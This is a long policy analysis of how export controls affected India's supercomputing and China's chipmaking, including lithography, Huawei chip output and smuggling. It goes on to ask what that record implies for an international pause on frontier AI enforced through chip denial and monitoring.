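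American officials had a reason to consider PARAM in making this change, since refusing a computer achieves little if the buyer can make an equally good one. But the bigger problem, according to Goodman and colleagues, was that ordinary American computers were becoming as fast as the ones the rules were meant to control. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. By 1995 Goodman and colleagues thought controls couldn't work below a level of 4,000 to 5,000, far above anything India had built.

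The United States also kept loosening its controls on computer exports after India's nuclear tests of May 1998, despite the sanctions that followed. From December 22, 1999, American companies could sell India some high-performance computers without applying for a license each time, according to the U.S. Commerce Department.

India is not among the leaders in supercomputing. Its highest entry in the November 2024 edition of the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, was C-DAC's AIRAWAT at 136th, the government told the Lok Sabha. A newer machine at the weather center that received the Cray ranked 189th. India still depends on foreign chips, as C-DAC did in 1991. The national supercomputing program lets its builders import processors, memory and circuit boards that they can't get locally, according to another answer to the Lok Sabha.

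### Who lost time?

The weather forecasters waited about two and a half years from Gandhi's request to the contract. India caused some of that delay by rejecting inspections and holding out for a newer model, and any purchase this large would have taken time. American caution probably delayed them by a year or two, and left them at first with half the processors they had wanted.

Nuclear scientists lost more. If they had been able to use a Cray when India signed the contract in 1988, they would have had a fast computer about four years before ANUPAM. But the wait didn't stop India from making a bomb, since it had tested one in 1974, two years before the first Cray-1 was delivered. Faster computers might have helped India improve its designs, but nobody has published an estimate of how much the wait slowed that work.

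The researchers in Bangalore waited about two years for a Cray they never got. PARAM was available by then, but they would have had to rewrite their programs to use it.

The refusal probably helped the engineers who built India's computers. It gave C-DAC a purpose, a budget and customers who couldn't easily buy a Cray instead. The controls did more harm to computer users than to computer makers, as CoCom's did in the Soviet Union.

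| Question | Weather forecasting | Nuclear research | Indian-built supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the program begin? | 1985, when Gandhi asked Reagan for a supercomputer | No clear date; work on parallel computing began shortly before 1992 | 1987, when India decided to build one; C-DAC opened in August 1988 |
| When did denial begin to bite? | 1986, during the dispute over safeguards | 1988, when India bought a Cray that nuclear scientists couldn't use | It didn't; delays in buying a Cray helped start the program |
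| When did it reach its goal? | May 1988, with the contract for a smaller Cray | 1992, with the first ANUPAM | August 1991, with the PARAM 8000 |
| What is the best published estimate of the delay? | None; the dates suggest one or two years | None; the dates suggest about four years at most | None; probably no delay |
| What else slowed it? | India's objections to inspections and to older models | Outdated computers, and the work of adapting programs | Lack of a chip industry, and inexperience with parallel computing |

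## Did export controls hold back China's chipmakers?

Export controls did little to slow China's chipmakers before 2018, but they have probably delayed them by several years since. China was seven to ten years behind the United States in 1986 and two years or less behind by 2002, largely because it used foreign machines and partners. Since 2019 it has been unable to buy the most advanced machine for printing chips. Its factories have kept improving without it, but they have fallen further behind the leaders and can't make enough AI chips.

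China had decades of fairly loose controls followed by tight ones, which allows a before-and-after comparison that the Soviet case doesn't.

### How the controls on China loosened

CoCom at first treated China more strictly than the Soviet Union. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) recounts that members dropped these extra restrictions in 1957, then introduced new ones on 42 items in 1969 to hinder Chinese nuclear testing.

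The new restrictions didn't last, because Japan, Britain and France wanted to sell to China. A Japanese company suggested that Prime Minister Tanaka take computers as souvenirs on his 1972 visit to China. His government liked the idea but couldn't get CoCom's approval. By March 1975, CoCom members had removed every item except computers from the 42-item list. By the 1980s, China faced much milder restrictions than the Soviet Union, according to Asia Times.

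When CoCom closed in 1994, its members kept their controls on the basis of "national discretion", according to a U.S. House Select Committee. The Wassenaar Arrangement retained this principle.

*Export Controls*, a 2002 report by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, found that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not affected China's ability to get chipmaking equipment. The United States was the only member concerned about these purchases. Members also shared no export information on 97 percent of the electronics items on the arrangement's control list.

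In May 1998, the United States refused to let the American company Emcore sell a machine to a research institute in Hebei because it feared the Chinese military would use it. The German company Aixtron then sold the institute an equivalent machine, so the refusal only moved a multimillion-dollar sale from one company to another. Washington complained to the German government.

### Two generations behind

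According to the GAO, American officials tried to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the most advanced chipmaking. The departments of Commerce, Defense and State denied that this was their policy, but a senior Commerce official had described the practice in March 2001 and confirmed it after leaving office. The Commerce Department also acknowledged in its reply to the GAO that it limited "certain exports" in this way.

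If export controls were meant to hold back China's chipmakers, they failed. The GAO found that China's best factories were at most one generation behind. The United States approved most license applications for chipmaking equipment and had never checked how Chinese buyers used the American machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) warned that a newer licensing program might not ensure that Chinese buyers used the equipment as intended.

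The table shows how the lag changed. The first two rows use the GAO's figures for what each country was making in selected years, so those lags are approximate. The last two rows compare TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader, with SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The dates for TSMC come from *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026).

| Process node | Leader | China | Lag in years |
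|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | United States, 1994–95 | 1999 | 4 to 5 |
| 180 nm | United States, 1999 | 2001–02 | 2 to 3 |
| 7 nm | TSMC, 2018 | SMIC, by 2023 | About 5 |
| 2 nm | TSMC, by 2026 | Not yet | At least several |

Foreign companies did much to close the early gap. Of China's eight newest major chip factories in 2002, five were joint ventures with companies such as NEC and Philips, and foreign investors wholly owned the other three. One of those three was SMIC, which Taiwanese managers had founded in 2000 with international money and which started with a 180 nm process.

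After that, China stopped catching up. According to an article in China Leadership Monitor, the country was one or two generations behind the rest of the industry before October 2022. That gap is close to what American officials had wanted in 2001, but the controls may not have caused it.

Export controls probably weren't the main reason China's chipmakers lagged. China could still buy most chipmaking machines, and when Washington refused a sale, a European or Japanese company could often supply the machine instead. Chipmaking is hard even with the right machines. In 2002 a new factory cost over $1 billion, and making a chip took about 250 steps. A factory with less experienced engineers will ruin more chips, and by the time it has solved its problems, the leader may have moved to the next generation of chips. SMIC would probably have trailed TSMC by a few years under any export policy.

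China also still depended on imported equipment. In 2002 its own machines weren't good enough for modern factories, and Chinese companies bought better ones abroad. That dependence made the later controls much more powerful.

### The controls tighten

Chipmakers use lithography to print circuits, shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML is a good example of a chokepoint because an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and the company depends on 5,100 suppliers.

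In 2019 the United States persuaded the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and none has entered the country since. In 2020 Huawei, China's leading designer of advanced chips, launched a new phone processor and then lost its foreign supply. Phones with its Kirin processors didn't return to the market until August 2023, according to Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026).

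Until October 2022, Washington mostly applied export controls to named companies such as Huawei. It then extended them to advanced chipmaking anywhere in China, with the stated aim of keeping the country more than one or two generations behind.

The controls still left large gaps. Chinese companies imported about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines between 2021 and 2024. These machines are a generation older than EUV machines but remain very useful. The Dutch government has since restricted many of the advanced models, though Chinese factories can buy at least one suitable type. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would stop those sales too.

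The latest American rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and targets Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. Training a frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of chips.

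Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think buyers there might pass the chips on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for American companies.

Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that, under the new rule, officials will consider license applications for these data centers case by case. The rule also formally cancels the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a wider set of controls that Washington never enforced.

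### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

SMIC made 7 nm chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. According to TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, the best DUV machines can print 28 nm features in one exposure. To make finer features, a factory must expose the same layer several times and align each pattern almost perfectly with the last, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

TSMC also started its 7 nm production in 2018 without EUV. The Dutch refusal in 2019 therefore didn't stop SMIC from copying TSMC's first 7 nm process, but it made going below 7 nm much harder, since EUV is the practical way to make those chips.

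SMIC has continued to improve its process. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's newest 7 nm-class process. The process fits more transistors into the same area than earlier versions but is significantly less efficient than its global competitors. Epoch AI, a research group, puts its density at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half that of the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest AI chips.

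China is also short of 7 nm manufacturing capacity. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that this is a more immediate problem for China than designing good chips. A second Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, is reportedly preparing to make 7 nm chips, according to TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts "Chinese ASML" by 2030* (2026).

### How many AI chips can Huawei make?

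Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and its chips are much faster. Epoch AI compares the two companies by converting their output into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100 equivalents per chip | About 0.6 | About 3.9 |
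| Total H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is nearly seven times as powerful on average. Huawei's total output of computing power is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range. The real difference is probably larger, since Nvidia has better software and its customers can use more of each chip's power.

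The comparison is less one-sided on price. Epoch AI assumes Huawei's newest chip costs about $20,000, half the price of a leading Nvidia chip. At those prices, Nvidia offers about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar. But the two offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from memory, which matters more than raw speed for some uses. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting many of them. One of its systems links 384 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72.

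SMIC's manufacturing problems affect the design of Huawei's chips. The share of silicon pieces without a defect falls exponentially as their area increases. If a factory averages one fatal defect for every 500 square millimeters, about 26 percent of pieces measuring 665 square millimeters would have no such defect, compared with 45 percent of pieces measuring 400. Those are roughly the sizes Huawei used in its main 2025 chip and its 2026 chip, respectively. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller size because it now relies more on SMIC.

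The worst shortage in 2026 is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. The Chinese memory company CXMT has only begun to make it in quantity. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei has partly avoided the problem by designing one version of its chip for slower, more common memory, and that version makes up half of Huawei's expected 2026 output.

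### Stockpiles and smuggling

Huawei has also relied heavily on foreign parts. A teardown of its main 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC apparently didn't know the dies were for Huawei. The case resembles Pakistan's use of front companies, except that Huawei needed a factory to make something Huawei had designed, so the manufacturer had to be deceived about the customer.

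American rules now make it harder for unapproved companies to order advanced chips. Manufacturers must presume that any advanced chip such a company orders is controlled, and the November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to prove otherwise.

Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about a third of which would use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. About 430,000 would use Samsung memory stockpiled by the end of 2024 or memory smuggled in during 2025, and another 80,000 would use newly smuggled memory. Only 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

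More smuggling would help Huawei, but not enough for it to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

These figures leave out finished Nvidia chips that reach China illegally, so China's total supply is larger than Huawei's output. In November 2026 members of Congress were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into chip diversion through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The case shows that diversion is a serious concern, but a few investigations can't establish its scale, and smugglers have good reason to hide how many chips they move.

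### Can China build its own lithography machines?

China is trying to build its own alternative to ASML's EUV machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. The team used parts from older ASML machines, according to TrendForce (2025). The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Asia Times says Huawei is coordinating the effort, which involves thousands of engineers.

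Even with a working chip, China would still be far from commercial production. ASML shipped its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers didn't use the technology commercially until 2019. If China takes the same 13 years from its prototype, it will reach commercial production in 2038. Low and colleagues reason similarly from ASML's history and expect commercial EUV production in China in the late 2030s.

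China could develop EUV faster than ASML did, because its engineers know that the technology works and can study older machines. But it could also take longer, because it has to replace many of the specialist suppliers that ASML had in several countries. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) quotes Ahn Ki-hyun, a South Korean industry expert, who points out that Nikon and Canon never succeeded with EUV despite their long experience in lithography.

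Chinese announcements about EUV warrant some caution. In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with a claimed output of more than 15 watts, while commercial machines need about 500. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* reports that Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that such announcements may partly be meant to convince Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Another expert noted that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results.

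Home-made DUV machines would arrive sooner and let China make many more 7 nm chips. Low and colleagues expect large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. They also cite Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully home-made DUV machines by 2030. The forecasts may differ partly because Low and colleagues are predicting when the machines will make 7 nm chips on a large scale, which takes longer than building them.

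*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026) puts China's current output of lithography machines at five a year, compared with 130 at ASML. At that rate, China would need 36 years to replace the 180 DUV machines it imported in 2021–2024. Chinese companies are much stronger in machines for other steps, such as etching silicon and depositing thin layers on it, so the lithography controls restrict the equipment that China is weakest at making.

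### How long is the delay?

Export controls on lithography machines may have delayed China's chipmakers much more than its toolmakers. Without controls, the chipmakers could have bought EUV machines from about 2019. If they have to wait until the late 2030s for Chinese ones, the controls will have delayed them by almost 20 years. Chinese toolmakers may not have lost any time, because they would have had fewer customers and less government money if ASML's machines had been on sale. Controls on computers had a similar effect in the Soviet Union and India, where computer users lost more than computer makers.

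Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but some of that gap would exist without export controls. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, comes closer to estimating the delay from controls. It calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. On that estimate, refusing the sale would delay China's supply of computing power by at least two or three years.

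According to the same analysis, Huawei would still produce less than half of Nvidia's output even if its production grew a hundredfold by 2027. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which put Huawei's production at about 4 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output. A hundredfold increase would bring it to nearly four times that output.

SMIC's record gives another rough estimate of the delay. Before the tighter controls, China was one or two generations behind, or about two to four years by the GAO's count. In 2026 SMIC's best process is still in the 7 nm class, which TSMC reached eight years earlier. If the gap would have stayed the same without the controls, they have added four to six years. The actual figure is probably lower, since SMIC's newest process is better than a first-generation 7 nm one, and SMIC might have struggled with EUV machines even if it could have bought them. But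 the delay will grow each year that TSMC advances and SMIC can't follow.

The effect on AI models is harder to measure. A developer whose chips are half as fast can use twice as many, at a higher cost. Huawei's expected output of 1.5 million chips is far more than a single frontier training run needs, so China can probably still train some very large models. The shortage is more likely to limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many users they can serve. Until November 2026, they could also rent foreign chips abroad, which American rules did not directly restrict. Chip controls don't stop researchers from learning methods from published work.

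A three- or four-year lag in chips doesn't imply a similar lag in AI models. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* notes that Chinese models have kept advancing despite the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis argues that Chinese developers still trail the leading American ones and that more Nvidia chips would help them catch up. If so, the controls are slowing them, but the gap between models also reflects differences in talent, data and money.

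### Did the controls speed up Chinese production?

Many critics say that controls pushed China to build what it used to buy. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Those companies would probably have bought more from Nvidia if they could have. SMIC reported record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, almost 91 percent of it from China. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites observers who call the move to Chinese chips irreversible whatever Washington does.

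But China was already trying to become self-sufficient. The GAO described this as a stated Chinese goal in 2002, and the government issued a national chip policy in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compares chipmaking with solar power. The United States placed no export controls on machines for making solar cells, and China came to dominate both the cells and the machines anyway. The paper argues that chipmaking equipment turned out differently mainly because it is much more complex.

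The solar industry shows that China can replace foreign suppliers without an embargo, but the chip controls may still have affected how quickly it did so. They gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei and to help local suppliers fix their problems, which the companies might not have done while better foreign products were available.

Supporters of the controls answer that the effects come with a lag. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a paper from the American AI policy institute IAPS, says the controls on equipment have already "significantly set back" Chinese production of AI chips. The timing fits the idea of a lag fairly well. China bought DUV machines while the rules were still tightening, SMIC didn't need EUV to reach 7 nm, and Huawei relied partly on TSMC dies and stockpiled memory. The controls therefore looked weaker than they were for several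 years. Once the stockpiles are gone, Huawei's output will depend much more on what China can make.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of what CoCom's record implies for today's controls, is more doubtful, arguing that control lists tend to grow, which makes them harder to enforce and tempts other suppliers to defect. The American list has grown from one type of machine in 2019 to rented computing power in 2026. But EUV machines are much harder to smuggle than computers, and only one company makes them, so CoCom's record may be a poor guide to the control on those machines.

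Both sides can be partly right. China can make more chips than it would have without the controls and still have fewer in total, because imports have fallen by more than home production has risen. The next few years should help settle how much each effect matters. Epoch AI expects home production of high-bandwidth memory to catch up somewhat, with Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory shrinking from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. It expects no such progress in transistor density, where China still lacks EUV.

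| Question | Lithography machines | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| When did the program begin? | No clear date; the EUV prototype was ready in early 2025 | SMIC began in 2000; the national chip policy dates from 2014 |
| When did denial begin to bite? | 2019, when the Netherlands blocked an EUV sale | 2020 for Huawei; October 2022 for advanced chipmaking generally |
| When did it reach its goal? | Not yet; forecasts for commercial EUV production center on the late 2030s | 7 nm by 2023; still well behind TSMC in 2026 |
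| What is the best published estimate of the delay? | None for toolmakers; for chipmakers, Low and colleagues' forecast implies almost 20 years without EUV | At least two or three years in computing power, from the Council on Foreign Relations analysis; the dates suggest at most four to six in chipmaking |
| What else slowed it? | The complexity of the machines, and a lack of specialist suppliers | Lack of experience, low yields, and the cost of new factories |

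## What does the record imply for a pause enforced through chips?

If China stayed outside a chip-based pause, it would probably catch up with the paused leaders within a few years, even if losing access to chips slowed it a great deal. If China joined, the pause could last much longer, because the remaining holdouts are further behind. Earlier supplier cartels are only a partial guide, since their leading members kept improving their own technology while denying it to others.

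### When the leader stops

CoCom's members kept building faster computers throughout the embargo, so it could work without stopping Soviet progress. If Soviet industry advanced at half the American pace, for example, it fell another six months behind every year. In a pause, the leader stops advancing, so any progress by a holdout narrows the gap, and a holdout that keeps progressing will eventually catch up.

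Suppose a holdout is G years behind, meaning that at its former pace it would need G years to reach the point where the leader stopped. If losing access to chips slows it to a fraction r of that pace, it needs G/r years instead. For example, a holdout that is six months behind and slows to a quarter of its former pace arrives in two years, so denying it chips adds a year and a half.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, they think the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years.

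| Gap when the leader stops | Years to catch up at full pace | At half pace | At a quarter | At a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (China outside the pause) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 years (China inside it) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

Getting China to join therefore quadruples the time at any given pace. Without China, the coalition would get eight years only by slowing Chinese developers to a sixteenth of their former pace.

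The table shows how long a holdout takes to reach the leader's last model, but that model may not be dangerous. If danger starts one year of progress beyond it, a holdout that is half a year behind and progressing at a quarter of the normal pace needs six years to get there. The holdout may also slow down once it catches up, because it will have nobody left to copy, just as Soviet engineers couldn't copy an IBM computer until IBM had finished it.

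Nuclear policy offers a precedent for a leader that stops. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, distinguishes "develop and deny", in which a state builds a technology but won't share it, from "desist and discourage", in which it gives the technology up and asks others to do the same. CoCom was a case of develop and deny. The United States has mostly followed desist and discourage on reprocessing since 1976, when President Ford announced a moratorium. Most states don't reprocess, but Britain, France, Japan and Russia went ahead. The United States could accept these exceptions because the four countries were allies or already had the bomb, but a pause on AI couldn't tolerate exceptions that large.

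### How quickly the need for chips falls

Better training methods and data reduce the computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, so a holdout can catch up without getting more chips.

Suppose a holdout has a tenth of the compute it needs to match the leader's last model. If the compute required falls threefold a year, the holdout will have enough after about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). If it falls sixfold a year, that takes about 1.3 years. This is another way of estimating the same countdown, so the result shouldn't be added to the figures in the table above.

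A holdout that also gets more chips will have a shorter wait. If its compute doubles every year while the compute it needs falls threefold, the shortage shrinks sixfold a year, and the wait is again 1.3 years.

Estimates of the real rate vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The paper also estimates that the cost of running models fell 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

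Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) got a central estimate of sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined scores from 38 tests into one capability scale. To see how much extra compute alone helps, they compared large and small models that Meta had trained with the same methods. They attributed the remaining improvement in leading models to better methods and data.

That remainder was 0.297 units a year on their scale. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units, so a year of better methods did as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But the 0.168 is an average over three families of models. The newest family alone implies about twentyfold a year, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

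A holdout may advance faster by following a path that others have already found than by breaking new ground. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability will fall about twentyfold over the next year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. At twentyfold, a holdout with a tenth of the compute originally needed could match that capability in about nine months.

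A holdout short of chips would probably also improve more slowly than any of these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Leading developers were increasing their compute about fourfold a year, so the benefits of these two changes kept growing and looked like a steady stream of new ideas. The gains would have been much smaller if compute had stayed the same, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains.

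Discovering new methods may also take a lot of chips. A University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test (*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Epoch AI).

If the computing needs of a holdout short of chips fell only 1.5-fold a year, it would take 5.7 years to make up a tenfold shortage. The same denial could therefore delay a holdout by anywhere from nine months to nearly six years, depending on a rate that nobody has measured well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data. That would probably help a holdout, since data is easier to copy or buy than chips.

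Cutting a holdout's compute from a tenth of what it needs to a hundredth only doubles the wait, from 2.1 to 4.2 years at the threefold rate. Sudden discoveries could shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced compute needs about sevenfold. A similar discovery on the first day of a pause would cut the 2.1-year wait to about four months.

### Are chips easier to deny than earlier goods?

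Chips are easier to deny than centrifuge parts in some ways, but a pause also removes one of the cartel's usual advantages.

| | AI chips | Closest earlier case | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Very few | Jet engines for South Africa | The cartel |
| Quantity needed | 10,000 to 100,000 for a frontier model | Soviet chipmaking equipment | The cartel |
| Speed of obsolescence | Fast in a race, but much less important in a pause | Basic centrifuges | The holdout |
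| Stock already delivered | Large in China | India's plutonium in 1974 | The holdout |
| Renting foreign machines | Common until November 2026 | India's first Cray | The cartel |

**Suppliers.** Acton reports that about 110 states can make at least some of the ordinary industrial components used in nuclear plants. By contrast, *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), another MIRI paper, reports that a few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips. Modern jet engines also had few suppliers when South Africa wanted them. The comparison with South Africa fits most possible holdouts, but not China, which makes some AI chips. If China stayed outside the pause, it could also sell chips to other holdouts, as it once sold missiles to states that the missile regime's members had refused.

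**Quantity.** The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Barnett says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. Pakistan could make good use of the 1,000 centrifuge parts that got past French officials, but a developer that gets only a tenth of the chips it needs must train a smaller model or wait much longer. Soviet chip factories had a similar problem because they needed many large machines.

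The advantage disappears once someone has trained a dangerous model. That model can run on a few chips, and the files for the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A stolen model would work almost immediately, whereas Pakistan still needed years of engineering after Khan stole the blueprints.

Old chips lose much of their value in a race because rivals have better ones, but they become more useful each year during a pause. Training methods improve while the capability a violator is trying to reach stays the same. Similarly, a basic centrifuge of the 1953 design can still produce uranium for a bomb.

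**Existing stock.** Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute. That implies a total of about two million, or 20 times what Barnett's larger training run needs. These chips belong to many owners and are already in use, but a determined government could gather enough of them. India was in a similar position in 1974, when it could already make its own plutonium. States that expect a pause may also stockpile chips, as South Africa did with weapons before the arms embargo against it became binding.

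A supplier that rents out a machine keeps it and can cut off the user at any time. The nearest parallel is India's first Cray, because Americans controlled access to it. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after Chinese companies could no longer buy them. Data centers in those countries rented computing power to Chinese customers.

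The American rule of November 2026 was meant to end this. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule's limit covers customers who rent through an intermediary and linked data centers that share work. It can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data center later starts serving Chinese companies.

The early reaction suggests that rented chips mattered a lot. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, called the new rule, together with American efforts to stop Chinese companies from training on the output of American models, a short-term "total lockdown". Companies that only build AI into their products had noticed little difference. Alibaba said it was training its next models on its own chips.

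EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent was delaying its next model and that Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028. This is some evidence that denying chips to a holdout slows it down, but it covers only a few weeks, and the companies may have other reasons for the delays.

### What would members give up?

A chip cartel's members would give up sales to holdouts, and their own AI companies would buy fewer chips for training. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of the total lost sales. The American share of the satellite market fell sharply after the 1999 export controls, but buyers could turn to European companies. AI developers have fewer alternatives, so a cartel that included every major chipmaker would lose less business to competitors.

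Chipmakers would still have a strong reason to lobby against a pause. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that the company's chips were being diverted and pressed President Trump for more access to China, according to Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated Washington’s China Hawks*. Nvidia argued that sales would make China dependent on American chips. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* counters that China already depends on them and is still investing heavily in its own. Huang resigned in November 2026 amid a scandal over a customer that the US government had investigated for smuggling.

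China can also retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not. During the 2025 trade war, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Trump then backed down, and his administration delayed or softened measures that might have angered Beijing. A coalition trying to deny China chips for years would have to withstand the same pressure.

Past cartels have lasted long enough for a useful pause. CoCom lasted more than four decades without a treaty, and the missile regime has existed since 1987. But Galeev and Sastry point out that the United States was the only one of CoCom's 17 members to control the resale of its goods by other countries. Unlike CoCom, a chip coalition would have to form during a race.

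A pause would also require more of its members than CoCom did, because a member that secretly broke it could end up with the best AI in the world, while a CoCom member that cheated made some extra money. Each member would therefore want proof that the others had stopped.

### Knowing where the chips are

CoCom members often lost track of goods after export, which made front companies useful. Galeev and Sastry support a registry of AI chips, an idea they take from Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird. With a registry, American officials would at least know who was supposed to have each exported chip.

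Barnett wants new chips to stop working unless they can securely confirm their location. A smuggler could no longer send a chip to Malaysia and quietly move it to China. This would improve on earlier controls, since a centrifuge part sent no signal when it left Dubai. He would also discourage sales to small buyers, who could rent from large data centers instead.

But location checks don't help with chips that lack them, including most of those already delivered and any that a holdout makes for itself. Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors with physical access. They say that remote checks are at an early stage and that owners could avoid some by refusing to update a chip's software.

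Nuclear inspectors can check an enrichment plant's books against its stock because, as Acton explains, the amount of uranium entering the plant must equal the amount leaving it. Chips can also be counted, but nobody has a reliable opening count. Some governments are starting to collect data on chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

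A developer could also split a training run among many small sites that escape monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though he admits a skilled developer might evade such checks.

### Proposals that rely on denying chips

MIRI's draft agreement is the most detailed proposal for a pause enforced through chips. The United States and China would lead it, and members would ban any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that many to train. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

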